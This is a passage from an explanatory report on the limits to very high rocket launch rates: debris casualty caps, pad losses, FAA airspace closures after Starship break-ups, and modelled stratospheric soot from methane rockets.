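US rockets carry a flight termination system to prevent this. For decades, safety officers followed each rocket by radar and could send a radio command to destroy it. Falcon 9 and Starship do the job with onboard computers:

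1. The computer tracks the rocket's position and speed, using satellite navigation and motion sensors.
2. Several times a second, it calculates where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.
3. It compares that point with boundaries that safety analysts loaded before the flight.
4. If the point crosses a boundary, the computer fires explosive charges that split the tanks.

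Splitting the tanks stops the engines and lets the propellant burn in the air instead of exploding on the ground. The automated system also saves the range a lot of work. Colvin and colleagues quote a commander who said in 2017 that it had reduced the "main launch footprint" by 60% and the cost of a launch by over half.

The flight termination system can also fail. On Starship's first test flight, in April 2023, the charges fired but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds, so SpaceX had to fit stronger ones. Even when the system works perfectly, it breaks the rocket into thousands of pieces that still fall and also affect aircraft.

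### One casualty for every 10,000 launches

The FAA limits the danger to the public by capping expected casualties at 1 in 10,000 per launch. A casualty here means a death or serious injury. For each way a rocket could fail, analysts multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

expected casualties = chance of failure × area that debris makes deadly × people per unit of area

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking up over land where one person lives per square kilometre, and its debris would kill or injure anyone within a total area of 0.01 km². The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0002, twice the cap. The company would have to choose another route, clear people from the area or show that its rocket is more reliable.

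For a few launches a year, the cap is strict. But it applies to each launch separately, so the permitted harm grows with the number of launches. At Louisiana's planned rate,

10,950 launches × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.1 casualties a year

If each launch met the FAA's cap on expected casualties, a million launches a year could cause 100 casualties. The FAA applies the same cap separately to re-entry from orbit, so returning ships could double that number. These figures are upper limits, because many launches are well below the cap.

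The FAA also caps the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in a million per launch. Someone living at the edge of the Louisiana site who faced that risk 10,950 times a year would have about a 1% chance of death or serious injury each year. Few people would accept that, and it is hard to imagine a regulator allowing it, so the FAA would probably need a yearly limit as well at very high launch rates. To hold the total to one casualty a year at a million launches, each launch would have to be 100 times safer than the current cap on total risk to the public requires.

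This makes debris a damage limit, but operators can raise that limit by flying more reliable rockets or keeping people out of the places where debris might fall.

### How rockets compare with airliners

Of the 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, eight failed, or about one in 41. Mature rockets fail less often. By the end of 2025, Falcon 9 had flown nearly 600 times, with two missions lost in flight and a third rocket destroyed on the pad, or about one loss in 200. Airliners have roughly one fatal accident in 5 million flights, so Falcon 9's loss rate is about 25,000 times as high.

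| Launches a year | Casualties a year at the FAA's launch cap | Rockets lost a year at Falcon 9's rate | Rockets lost a year at the airliner rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 100 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

At Falcon 9's failure rate, a million launches a year would destroy almost 14 rockets a day. Operators in a very rich economy could afford these losses if every rocket fell into empty ocean. If there were coastal towns nearby, residents would surely stop the launches long before they reached a million a year.

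Rockets may never be as safe as airliners. An airliner that loses an engine can land on the other one, and its structure is much stronger than normal flight requires. A rocket is mostly propellant, so it has little weight to spare for such margins. Starship's booster can lose some of its 33 engines, but an engine that bursts can disable others, and the ship has no backup for its heat shield.

Frequent flights should help make rockets more reliable. Engineers can inspect a rocket that comes back, and a rare fault shows up sooner when the fleet flies more often. Showing with 95% confidence that a rocket fails less than once in N flights takes about 3N flights in a row without a failure. For Starship, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 such flights, which is three years at 10,000 flights a year or 11 days at a million a year. SpaceX changes its designs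 often, however, and flights of an older version only partly count as evidence for a new one.

### New Glenn's pad and how long the repair took

Blue Origin had only one pad for New Glenn when the rocket exploded, and has not launched another since. Dave Limp, the company's chief executive, wrote in *New Glenn Return to Flight* (2026) that the blast destroyed the lightning tower, the hydraulic cylinders and the machine that carries the rocket to the pad and raises it. He also wrote that early evidence pointed to the rear of the first stage. The water tower, the propellant tanks and the oxygen and hydrogen tanks survived, which Limp called good luck because replacements take a long time to arrive.

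The company first hoped to fly again before the end of 2026. In November it moved the date to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). In a staff memo, Limp blamed delays in rebuilding the pad, partly due to summer storms, according to *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the new date holds, the gap will be seven to eight months, about half as long as SpaceX needed after its 2016 explosion in Florida, though SpaceX had other pads and less reason to hurry.

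Amazon, which had 48 internet satellites due to fly on New Glenn a few days after the test, has had to look elsewhere for launches. Blue Origin is building a second pad at the same complex, according to *Blue Origin adding second pad to Cape Canaveral launch complex*. This will help with ordinary repairs, but two pads close together could both be lost in one explosion. Chatman made a similar point about Complex 39A, where the Starship tower stands next to a Falcon 9 pad.

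### How many pads would be out of service

Replacing catches with launches in the earlier sum for wrecked towers gives the average number of pads that explosions would put out of service.

Falcon 9 wrecked one pad in nearly 600 flights through 2025. New Glenn lost its only pad after three flights, but new rockets fail more often, so Falcon 9's record is the better guide to a mature system. The table gives the results for 10,000 launches a year, which would need 11 working towers, each launching once every 9.6 hours.

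| Chance of losing a pad per launch | Repair takes 8 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 (Falcon 9) | 11 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

With Falcon 9's record and repairs as quick as Blue Origin's, SpaceX would need 22 towers to keep 11 working. The proportion stays the same at higher launch rates, so a million launches a year would need about 1,100 working towers and another 1,100 under repair. Failed catches would add to these totals, but a returning stage carries little propellant, so even a bad crash should do less damage than a full rocket exploding.

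Pad losses limit capacity, but mass production would help a lot. Blue Origin had to repair a one-of-a-kind pad, whereas a company with a thousand identical towers could store finished sections and send robots to bolt them together. If each repair took two weeks, fewer than one tower in 11 would be out of service at any time, even at Falcon 9's failure rate.

Investigations could delay launches longer than repairs would. After a serious accident, the FAA can ground a type of rocket until the company finds the cause. If every tower used the same type of rocket, one explosion could stop launches from all of them. At Falcon 9's overall loss rate, 10,000 launches a year would mean a lost rocket every week, and no investigation finishes that fast. Regulators would have to let other rockets of the same type keep flying after most accidents, as they do with airliners.

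### What empty surroundings change

Moving launches to a remote coast or an offshore platform reduces expected casualties in proportion to the number of people nearby. A site with a hundredth as many people under its flight paths could launch 100 times as often with the same expected casualties, or use a rocket 100 times as likely to fail. Platforms also make it easier to keep towers apart. Two platforms 10 km apart would be as far from each other as New Glenn's pad was from the one SpaceX used the next morning.

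Distance offers less protection from returning ships. A ship coming back from orbit crosses thousands of kilometres in its last half hour, often over land, and a platform's position changes only the end of that path. Repairs would probably also take longer offshore, because every replacement part has to arrive by sea and crews can work only in reasonable weather. Workers would have to leave the platform by boat or helicopter before each fuelling, so a launch every 9.6 hours would be practical only if machines did nearly all the work.

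## Starship and air traffic: closing airspace for launches and re-entries

A rocket that breaks up during its climb drops debris far beyond its launch site. On 16 January 2025, Starship's seventh test flight took off from Texas and headed for the Caribbean. About eight and a half minutes later, SpaceX lost contact with the ship, which had caught fire. The ship broke up above busy air routes.

The FAA closed a strip of airspace from the Bahamas to just east of St Martin, and a smaller area south of Key West. ProPublica reported that at least 11 aircraft were inside and took up to 15 minutes to leave. The FAA kept the airspace closed for another 71 minutes, and some aircraft circling outside began to run low on fuel. The pilots of an Iberia flight from Madrid with 283 people on board crossed the closed area at their own risk. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima cites FAA records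 showing that three aircraft carrying about 450 people faced the same choice. All three landed safely.

The break-up affected dozens of flights, according to a count by the tracking service Flightradar24 reported in NBC Connecticut (2025). The FAA stopped some of them at their departure airports, according to Via Satellite (2025). Fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey, damaging a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands but hurting nobody.

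The next ship broke up on 6 March, about 145 km above the Earth. This time the FAA had sent pilots the coordinates of the possible debris zones 100 minutes before lift-off. It closed the zones less than two minutes after the explosion; in January it had taken about four minutes after the data stopped, according to Daleo. At least five aircraft were inside and left within minutes, and the FAA reopened the airspace after about half an hour. The closure still delayed 171 departures by an average of 28 minutes, diverted 28 flights and put 40 more into holding patterns, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations*.

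Regulators and pilots disagreed about how dangerous this was. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's commercial space office, told ProPublica that the risk was within the agency's limits. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 80,000 members, saw a "high potential" for debris to hit an aircraft. It also complained that in January crews did not learn where the danger was until after the explosion, too late to plan around it.

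Neither the FAA nor SpaceX has released data on where the debris fell, so it is hard to tell who was right. The Space Force told the FAA when the March debris was down, but it had calculated this with computer models and had not tracked the pieces. A SpaceX executive, Shana Diez, said the January debris took "hours" to reach the ground, longer than the 86 minutes for which the FAA closed the airspace. This is plausible for light fragments, since a piece falling at 3 metres per second takes over an hour to descend from an airliner's cruising height of 12 km. Such pieces may be too light to do much harm, but one researcher told ProPublica that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy an aircraft.

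### Closing airspace before a launch or after a failure

The FAA protects aircraft from rockets with two kinds of airspace closure. It closes an aircraft hazard area before the launch. It sets the boundaries at least 72 hours ahead and publishes them in a notice to pilots. A debris response area stays open unless the rocket fails, in which case controllers close it, reroute the aircraft inside and warn others nearby (AVweb, *FAA Warns of Growing Space Launch Risks to Aircraft*).

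A hazard area delays flights on every launch, while a debris response area delays them only after a failure, when some aircraft are already underneath the debris. Without air resistance, a fragment dropped from 145 km would reach cruising height in under three minutes. Drag and the ship's sideways speed lengthen the fall, but heavy pieces could still arrive before every aircraft had left the area. The area's boundaries are also uncertain. FAA's *SAFO 26001 Airspace Management Considerations Space Launch Activities* (2026) warned pilots that debris from past failures had landed "within or near" the response areas.

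After the two break-ups, the FAA relied more on closing airspace in advance. The failures had raised its estimate of the chance of another, so for Flight 9 in May 2025 it extended the hazard area from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles (about 3,000 km). The larger area closed more than 70 air routes and covered the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos, according to the FAA's *Notice of Availability of the Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2025). The agency expected the closure to affect at least 175 flights, with delays of 40 minutes to two hours, and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours.

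Flight 9's booster then blew up over the Gulf. The FAA activated a debris response area, but most aircraft had already flown around the closed airspace, so it had to divert only one and hold another for 24 minutes. Closing the airspace in advance had largely prevented another scramble, but it also delayed flights that would have been safe if the rocket had worked.

### How many flights each Starship launch affects

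SpaceX needs new flight paths now that Starship goes into orbit and returns to Texas. The FAA estimated their effects in its *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures* (2026) and added another return path in its *Draft Tiered Environmental Assessment for SpaceX Starship Reentry Contingency Operations* (2026).

| Flight path | Length of closure | Aircraft affected per hour at busy times | Aircraft affected per closure |
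|---|---|---|---|
| Launch across northern Florida | 40 minutes to 2 hours | up to 200 | 133 to 400 |
| Return over Mexico and the southern edge of the US | 40 to 60 minutes | up to 200 | 133 to 200 |
| Return over the western US, from Oregon to Texas | 30 minutes | up to 600 | up to 300 |

Each Starship flight closes airspace twice, first for the launch, mostly east of the launch site, and later for the ship's re-entry, mostly west of it. The booster lands within about 10 minutes of lift-off, so the launch closure also covers its return.

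The closure across Florida is about as long as Flight 9's. SpaceX could instead launch south of Cuba, but that would affect more than 175 flights an hour, almost all of them international. The return path over Mexico is 3,700 nautical miles (6,900 km) long. The return path from Oregon crosses more than 90 high-altitude routes and would stop all flights at about 60 small airports. It could also delay departures from Las Vegas, Phoenix, Salt Lake City and Dallas. In September 2026 the FAA completed its review of this path and found no significant environmental impact (*Notice of Availability on the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment*, 2026).

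The FAA expects launches to cause an average delay of about 40 minutes. Many aircraft can fly around the closed area, but some long-haul flights don't carry enough fuel for the detour and have to wait on the ground.

SpaceX is now allowed 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, and at that rate these delays are a nuisance. The FAA assumes that 22 of the launches would take place in the daytime and affect at most 8,800 aircraft a year, and that the ships' returns would affect up to 6,600 more. SpaceX has proposed 456 launches a year from the same site. If the two closures for each flight always fell at busy times, they would affect roughly 120,000 to 320,000 aircraft a year, or about 1% to 2% of the some 16 million flights that the FAA handles.

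### When a temporary closure becomes permanent

The effect on a flight path depends on how much of the day it stays closed:

share of the day closed = closures per day × hours per closure ÷ 24

The result can exceed 100%, because the formula counts time twice when closures overlap. Thirty closures of two hours each come to 250% of a day. If launches are evenly spaced, anything above 100% simply means that the airspace never opens. If they happen at random times, some closures overlap while gaps remain elsewhere, and the share becomes

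share closed = 1 − e^(−s)

where s is the result of the first formula. The table applies both to a single flight path.

| Length of closure | 456 launches a year | 30 a day, evenly spaced | 30 a day, at random times | Launches a day that close the path permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10% | 100% | 92% | 12 |
| 1 hour | 5% | 100% | 71% | 24 |
| 40 minutes | 3.5% | 83% | 57% | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 63% | 46% | 48 |
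| 10 minutes | 0.9% | 21% | 19% | 144 |

The figures for 456 launches are averages over the whole year, but all the launches would be on weekdays, so two-hour closures would take up about 15% of weekday hours. Airlines could probably tolerate this, since thunderstorms sometimes close as much airspace for as long.

Musk has mentioned 30 launches a day for Louisiana. With two-hour closures, 12 launches a day, or 4,380 a year, would be enough to close the path permanently. Even with 40-minute closures, 30 evenly spaced launches a day would leave gaps of only eight minutes. An airliner covers 120 km in that time, which may not be enough to cross the hazard area.

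SpaceX could relieve this by launching in different directions. If half of Louisiana's rockets went east and half south, each path would have 15 launches a day and, with 40-minute closures, would be closed 42% of the time. But all the rockets would still share the airspace near the site, and adding pads there would only add closures.

Building more sites spreads the launches out, but their paths then cross more air routes. If each of the 91 sites needed for a million launches a year had one launch path as long as Flight 9's hazard area, the paths would total 270,000 km, nearly seven times the Earth's circumference. Launches from sites facing empty ocean would disturb few flights, but many of the returning ships would still cross continents.

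### Shorter windows and live tracking

The quickest way to shorten closures is to launch at the start of the launch window. The FAA's figure is 40 minutes for a rocket that does so and two hours for one that lifts off near the end. If every rocket left at the start, it would take 36 launches a day to keep a path closed around the clock, rather than 12.

Cancelled launches reduce this gain. If SpaceX abandoned a fifth of its countdowns, as its Florida plans allow for, and the airspace had already closed for each abandoned one, 30 launches a day would require about 37 closures. At 40 minutes each, they would fill the day.

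The FAA uses most of a 40-minute closure to clear aircraft out beforehand and put them back on course afterwards. The launch itself needs less time, because the ship has nearly reached orbital speed and left most of the hazard area behind by the time the booster lands. Better scheduling could shorten closures, and 10-minute closures would keep a path open for 79% of the day even with 30 evenly spaced launches a day. The shortest Starship closure the FAA has planned so far is 30 minutes, for returns from Oregon. Airspace users have asked the FAA to publish how long closures actually last.

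Live tracking helps controllers end a closure sooner. SpaceX streams Starship's position to an FAA system called the Space Data Integrator, and controllers reopen each sector of airspace within minutes of the rocket leaving it. When the FAA introduced the system in 2021, it reported that better procedures had already cut the average launch closure from more than four hours to just over two. Most of Starship's planned closures are shorter than that, so the approach works for successful flights.

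It works less well when a rocket breaks up, because the data stream usually stops and the pieces scatter. In January 2025, controllers had to rely on the ship's last known position and calculations made before launch. Radar that tracked the fragments would let the FAA close a smaller area and reopen it as soon as the last dangerous piece had fallen. Diez has said SpaceX would like the agency to get better at knowing where debris could end up.

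### Permanent corridors and night launches

If closures become very frequent, the FAA could close a corridor permanently and let airlines plan around it. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* argues that airlines may build predictable closures into their routes, schedules and prices. Off Florida's coast, rockets already use military warning areas, which pilots know to avoid when the areas are active.

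But nobody has set aside a permanent corridor as long as Starship needs. Suppose an airliner on a 2,000 km flight meets a closed corridor 3,000 km long, at right angles and exactly halfway along both. Going around the end would take it

2 × √(1,000² + 1,500²) ≈ 3,600 km

which is 1,600 km farther, or nearly two extra hours in the air. Waiting 40 minutes would be much better. Flying underneath is no use either, because debris falls all the way to the ground.

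Closing the corridor at fixed times would cause less disruption. With 30 launches a day and 10-minute closures, it could open for 38 minutes out of every 48. To handle an average of 200 aircraft an hour, controllers would have to send about 250 an hour across while it was open. Rockets would have to leave on schedule almost every time, and ships in orbit would also have to return in fixed slots.

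Night launches avoid most of the traffic. The FAA estimates that a launch across Florida affects as few as 10 aircraft an hour in the quietest part of the night, a twentieth of the daytime peak. SpaceX plans to make half of its 44 yearly launches from Kennedy Space Center between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to ClickOrlando's *Despite airspace, sonic boom concerns, FAA OKs Starship environmental plan for Florida* (2026). In its Texas assessment, the FAA assumes that only three of 25 launches will be at night.

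Night hours alone can't accommodate very high launch rates. Nine hours can hold 13 closures of 40 minutes each, and fitting in 30 would mean cutting them to 18 minutes. Night launches also disturb people on the ground more, and US noise rules count each one as ten daytime launches. Some satellites have to launch near dawn or dusk to reach their orbits, so operators can't move those launches to midnight.

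### How reliable Starship would have to be

If rockets almost never failed, the FAA could leave the airspace open. It has already shrunk the hazard areas for Falcon 9 as that rocket demonstrated its reliability. Starship's hazard areas grew after the failures in 2025, and those the FAA planned in 2026 were no shorter than Flight 9's.

FAA rules require a hazard area wherever debris would otherwise have more than a 1 in a million chance of hitting a given aircraft hard enough to hurt someone. A rough calculation shows what that demands. Suppose a ship breaks into 3,000 dangerous pieces over an area the size of New Jersey, or one piece for every 7.5 km². An airliner flying through while they fall presents a target of perhaps 750 square metres, counting the air it sweeps through as well as its wings and body. Its chance of a hit is

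750 m² ÷ 7,500,000 m² = 1 in 10,000

To stay within the rule, the rocket would have to fail above that area less than once in 100 flights. Five of Starship's 15 test flights have failed, though not all of them over air routes. Falcon 9 has lost about one in 300 missions in flight, which would be good enough. The number of pieces is a guess, so the one-in-100 limit could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

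Like the cap on expected casualties, this rule covers one launch at a time. Suppose the airspace stayed open and every failure caught 11 aircraft, as in January 2025. At Falcon 9's failure rate, 10,950 launches a year would lead to

10,950 × 1/300 × 11/10,000 ≈ 0.04 aircraft hit a year

or one every 25 years. A million launches would lead to nearly four a year, compared with about seven or eight fatal airliner accidents a year now. These estimates are on the high side, because some rockets would fail over empty ocean and some aircraft would get out of the way in time. On the other hand, they leave out the returning ships.

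At a million launches a year, no more than about one rocket in 110,000 could fail over air traffic if the danger is to be held to one aircraft a century. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 flights without such a failure, which is 33 years of launches at 10,000 a year, or four months at a million. Until then, the FAA would have to keep closing airspace for these flights.

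## Soot from 10,000 methane rockets a year: the NASA simulations

Launching from a remote coast or an ocean platform keeps noise and debris away from people, but it does little to limit the effects of soot, because winds spread soot over much of the globe from any launch site. Soot probably makes up less than 1% of a methane engine's exhaust, but in simulations it does far more harm than the other exhaust products.

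### Why soot stays in the stratosphere for years

Soot near the ground stays in the air for about five days on average because rain and snow remove most of it. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot can leave it in only two ways. It can sink under its own weight, but a particle 100 nanometres across at an altitude of 20 km falls less than 2 metres a day, or about 600 metres a year. Particles fall about 20 times as fast at 40 km, where the air is thinner, but they slow down again in the denser air below. Soot can also travel with the air, which enters the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts toward the poles and sinks there over one to several years.

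Estimates of how long rocket soot lasts in the atmosphere differ by about a factor of two. Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions*, found an average of about 48 months and calculated 22 months from an earlier study's results. They suspect the two models treat particle settling and vertical air movement differently. Smoke from very large wildfires takes 3 to 15 months to leave the lower stratosphere, according to *Vapor condensation in pyrocumulus smoke raises organic aerosol*. Rockets release much of their soot higher up, where it lasts longer.

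In *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions*, Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026) found that a tonne of rocket soot initially disturbs the Earth's energy balance more than 500 times as much as a tonne of soot from the ground. Most of the difference arises because rocket soot stays in the air about 125 times as long, 22 months compared with five days. The rest is probably because rocket soot is above the clouds, where it absorbs both direct sunlight and light that the clouds reflect.

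### Twenty-one simulations of the year 2050

Early studies of rocket soot dealt mainly with kerosene, the fuel that Falcon 9 burns. In *The Climate and Ozone Impacts of Black Carbon Emissions From Global Rocket Launches*, Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2022) simulated rockets releasing 10,000 t of soot a year, about ten times what rockets emitted at the time. The stratosphere warmed by up to 1.5 °C, and ozone over parts of the northern hemisphere fell by up to 16 Dobson units (DU) in some months. The world average for total ozone is about 300 DU. When they raised the soot to 30,000 and then 100,000 t a year, the effects grew almost in proportion.

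Maloney then joined a group led from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York that studied methane rockets. *Composition and Climate Impacts of increasing launches to Low Earth Orbit* (Tsigaridis, Field and colleagues, 2024) used the institute's climate model, ModelE, which calculates winds, clouds, chemistry and the growth of soot particles from the ground to about 65 km.

Each of their 21 simulations repeated the conditions expected in 2050 for 60 years. They discarded the first 10 years, while the soot was still building up, and averaged the other 50. One simulation had no rockets. The other 20 covered every combination of these choices:

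- **Launch site:** Cape Canaveral in Florida or Māhia in New Zealand.
- **Launch rate:** 1,000 or 10,000 a year, by a rocket that carries 80 t to orbit.
- **Exhaust:** soot alone, carbon monoxide alone, nitrogen oxides alone, water vapour alone, or all four together.

Running each pollutant separately showed that soot was responsible for nearly all of the important changes. The table gives the results for soot.

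| | No rockets | 1,000 launches a year | 10,000 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot from rockets (t a year) | 0 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| Soot in the whole atmosphere (t) | 92,000 | 110,000 | 298,000 |
| Largest warming in the stratosphere | – | about 1 °C | about 5 °C |
| Warming at the tropopause | – | about 0.3 °C | over 1.5 °C |
| Increase in stratospheric water vapour | – | 7% | 50% |
| Average ozone column | 313 DU | 2 DU less | 13 DU less |

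(The paper gives the two higher soot totals in teragrams, or millions of tonnes. This must be a misprint for gigagrams, or thousands of tonnes, because only those fit the emissions and lifetimes in the same paragraph.)

Fires, vehicles and factories on the ground emit 6.3 million tonnes of soot a year in the model, 75 times as much as the 10,000 rockets. Yet the rockets more than tripled the soot in the atmosphere. Dividing the extra soot by the yearly emissions gives its average time aloft:

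(298,000 − 92,000) ÷ 84,000 ≈ 2.5 years

At the lower launch rate, the same sum gives 2.1 years.

### From warm soot to lost ozone

The tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, is so cold that most of the water vapour in rising air freezes out before it gets through. This keeps the stratosphere extremely dry. Soot warms the tropopause, so more water vapour gets through. In the simulations, this added far more water to the stratosphere than the rocket exhaust, which raised the total by only 1% or 2%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper also describes an increase of up to 12% at the higher launch rate, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 50%.

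Sunlight and ozone turn some of the extra water into hydroxyl, a very reactive molecule. In their slides for *The future chemistry and climate impacts of large, fully-reusable methane-fueled rockets* (2024), Tsigaridis and colleagues attribute the ozone loss to this change in chemistry. At 10,000 launches a year, the loss is about 4% of the world's ozone, about twice the 2% that Barker and colleagues attribute to the chemicals that governments already regulate to protect the ozone layer.

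Scientists are less sure about the effect on ozone than about the warming. Tsigaridis and colleagues called the ozone response very complex and were still investigating it. Vliex and colleagues found that kerosene rockets slightly increased total ozone, but they used past weather data to drive their model, so soot in the model could not warm the air or let more water through the tropopause. They also left out ozone-destroying reactions on the surface of soot particles, as did the NASA team.

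Warmer air near the tropopause also reduced the number of high clouds, and the planet as a whole reflected slightly less sunlight. The change in reflection was statistically significant only near the poles.

Moving the launches from Florida to New Zealand put more of the soot in the southern hemisphere but otherwise changed its distribution very little. In *Dependence of Atmospheric and Climate Impacts on Launch Latitude and Seasonal Variation*, Wongprapinkul (2026) simulated 30,000 t of kerosene soot a year from six launch latitudes and found larger differences. Southern launches left more soot aloft and warmed the stratosphere more, while northern launches destroyed more ozone. A reviewer doubted that the simulations had run long enough for the soot to reach a steady level. If the pattern holds, operators could choose a site that reduces either the warming or the ozone loss, but not both.

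### Whether the ground would warm or cool

The NASA simulations held ocean temperatures fixed, so they cannot show whether the Earth's surface would warm or cool. Tsigaridis and colleagues also give no figure for radiative forcing, the usual measure of how a pollutant affects climate. Radiative forcing is the change, in watts per square metre, in the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses to space, and a positive forcing warms the planet.

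Two studies published in May 2026 calculated the forcing from existing kinds of rockets, most of which burn kerosene. Barker's team, led from University College London, compiled the pollution from launches and re-entries between 2020 and 2022 and projected it to 2029. They assumed that the propellant used to launch large satellite constellations would grow by 28% a year. By 2029, rockets would release about 870 t of soot a year (Dumé 2026, *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere*), compared with 728 t from Britain's passenger cars. Barker thinks the projection is probably too low because it uses data from the early years of the satellite boom.

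The London team gives two values for the forcing. Before the stratosphere has had time to warm, the forcing is +6.5 milliwatts per square metre. It is positive because soot absorbs sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected to space. Within months, the warmer stratosphere gives off more heat to space, while the air below still receives less sunlight. The forcing is then −6.4 milliwatts per square metre, which slightly cools the surface.

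Vliex and colleagues, who also allowed for the adjustment, found a net warming of 4.1 milliwatts from the launches of 2022. Soot contributed +8.2 milliwatts, and changes in ozone and water vapour cancelled about half of that. Both groups used the same chemistry model, GEOS-Chem, so it is surprising that they disagree on whether rockets warm or cool the surface. Neither result has been tested against climate measurements, because the effect is still far too small to detect.

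The 84,000 t of soot in NASA's higher scenario is 97 times the amount Barker and colleagues expect in 2029. If the soot's climate forcing grew in proportion, it would reach about 0.6 watts per square metre, roughly a quarter of the forcing from all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Even if the net effect were cooling, the stratosphere would still heat up. Barker compares rocket pollution to "an unregulated geoengineering experiment", meaning an attempt to cool the planet that nobody planned or checked for side effects.

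### The soot that nobody has measured

All of these results depend on the emission index, the grams of soot a rocket releases per kilogram of propellant. The National Academies' *Commercial Space Vehicle Emissions Modeling* explains that this single number sums up a complex series of chemical reactions in the engine and its exhaust, and describes emission indices as the most uncertain part of its own model.

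Nobody had published a soot measurement for methane engines, so Tsigaridis and colleagues guessed a value of 7.5 grams per kilogram (g/kg), a quarter of a common value for kerosene. They went lower because methane contains less carbon per hydrogen atom, but they stress that the true figure could be higher or lower. More than two years later, Vliex and colleagues left the one methane launch of 2022 out of their inventory because they knew of no measurements or estimates of its exhaust.

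Fischer, Fasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Launch Emission Assessment Tool (LEAT v1.0)*, use 5 g/kg for methane, but this is also an assumption, taken from an earlier study. The values for kerosene are not much more certain. Vliex and colleagues list values ranging from 8.8 to 40 g/kg. The range is wide partly because some values count the soot at the engine and others count what remains after the exhaust has mixed with air. A quarter of that range is about 2 to 10 g/kg.

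Starship's engines probably emit less soot. Falcon 9's engine drives its pumps with a small gas generator that burns a very fuel-rich mixture and vents the sooty exhaust overboard. Fischer and colleagues calculated that this generator produces most of the soot at the engine exit. Starship's Raptor has no such exhaust, because all the gas that drives its pumps then burns in the main chamber. In principle, an engine of this type that mixed its methane and oxygen perfectly would make no soot.

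Real engines do not mix methane and oxygen perfectly. Some protect their chamber walls with a film of cool fuel, which can turn to soot. Rocket-grade natural gas also contains traces of heavier hydrocarbons, although SpaceX's planned liquefiers should remove most of them. Fischer and colleagues found that standard combustion programs predict soot only in extremely fuel-rich mixtures, so these programs cannot settle the question.

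### Flying through the exhaust

Before February 2023, nobody had measured soot from a kerosene or methane rocket in flight. That month, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used a NASA WB-57F, a high-altitude research aircraft, to carry instruments through the exhaust trail of a kerosene rocket launched from Cape Canaveral. *In situ observations of a kerosene-fueled rocket plume sampled during SABRE 2023* (Thornberry, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the crew could not see the trail at night but crossed it twice by flying a planned search pattern.

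Thornberry and colleagues report possible surprises in the soot data but do not give an emission index. According to Universe Today's *Are satellite megaconstellations accidentally geoengineering the Earth*, the rocket was a Falcon 9, and Barker and colleagues used data from the same project to check their model.

The aircraft crossed the trail at just under 16 km, too low to show how much soot survives higher up. Near the ground, hot exhaust mixes with air and most of its soot burns up. Fischer and colleagues use a formula in which only 4% of the soot survives at altitudes up to 15 km. The share then rises steeply to 100% at about 42 km, where the air is too thin to burn any of it. By this formula, a sample taken at 16 km would contain less than a twentieth of the soot that left the engine. Scientists have to rely on the formula to estimate what the same engine leaves at 40 km, because research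 aircraft cannot fly high enough to check.

Vliex and colleagues estimate that this afterburning removes two-thirds of all rocket soot. Most of what it removes would have ended up in the troposphere, where rain would soon have washed it out. Without afterburning, the soot in the stratosphere would increase by only about 45%, so the details of afterburning matter less than how much soot leaves the engine.

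Engineers can measure soot from methane engines on the ground. *Towards Determining OH*, CH* and C2* Concentrations in LOX/Methane Rocket Engine Tests* (Lober, Knapp and Hardi, 2026) describes recordings of the light from methane engine exhaust at the German Aerospace Center's test site in Lampoldshausen. The researchers looked for the glow of paired carbon atoms, which can indicate that soot is forming. This is a first step, but it does not give the mass of the soot.

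Methane rocket plumes have not been measured in flight. The list of plume measurements in Fischer and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2026) includes none from a methane rocket. For its 2026 flights, NOAA lists an instrument that measures the number and mass of soot particles by heating them with a laser until they glow. Flying it through a Starship plume would provide the first emission index for a methane rocket, at least for one altitude. *Designing a mission concept for atmospheric plume measurements* (2025) proposes further flights with fast instruments, and with flexible plans because launches are often delayed. Measuring plumes in the upper stratosphere would require balloons, small rockets or instruments that observe the plume from a distance.

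### Soot from one flight of the reference rocket

Fischer and colleagues worked out where Starship burns its propellant, partly by matching their calculations to video of Flight 8. A third of the propellant burns below 19.5 km, half below 42.5 km and 64% below 100 km. With an emission index of 5 g/kg, they calculate that each launch leaves 4.9 t of soot in the air.

That is as much as 1,000 t of propellant would leave if none of its soot burned up. The reference rocket carries about 6% more propellant than their Starship, which makes little difference. In round numbers, then,

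soot per launch (tonnes) ≈ emission index (g/kg)

At NASA's soot emission rate of 7.5 g/kg, the reference rocket would leave about 7.5 t of soot per launch. Fewer than 120 flights would leave as much soot as Barker and colleagues expect from all the world's rockets in 2029.

Scaling up NASA's rocket gives about twice as much soot. It left 8.4 t for 80 t of cargo, equivalent to 16 t for the reference payload of 150 t. Much of the difference probably arises because Tsigaridis and colleagues assumed that afterburning stops at the tropopause.

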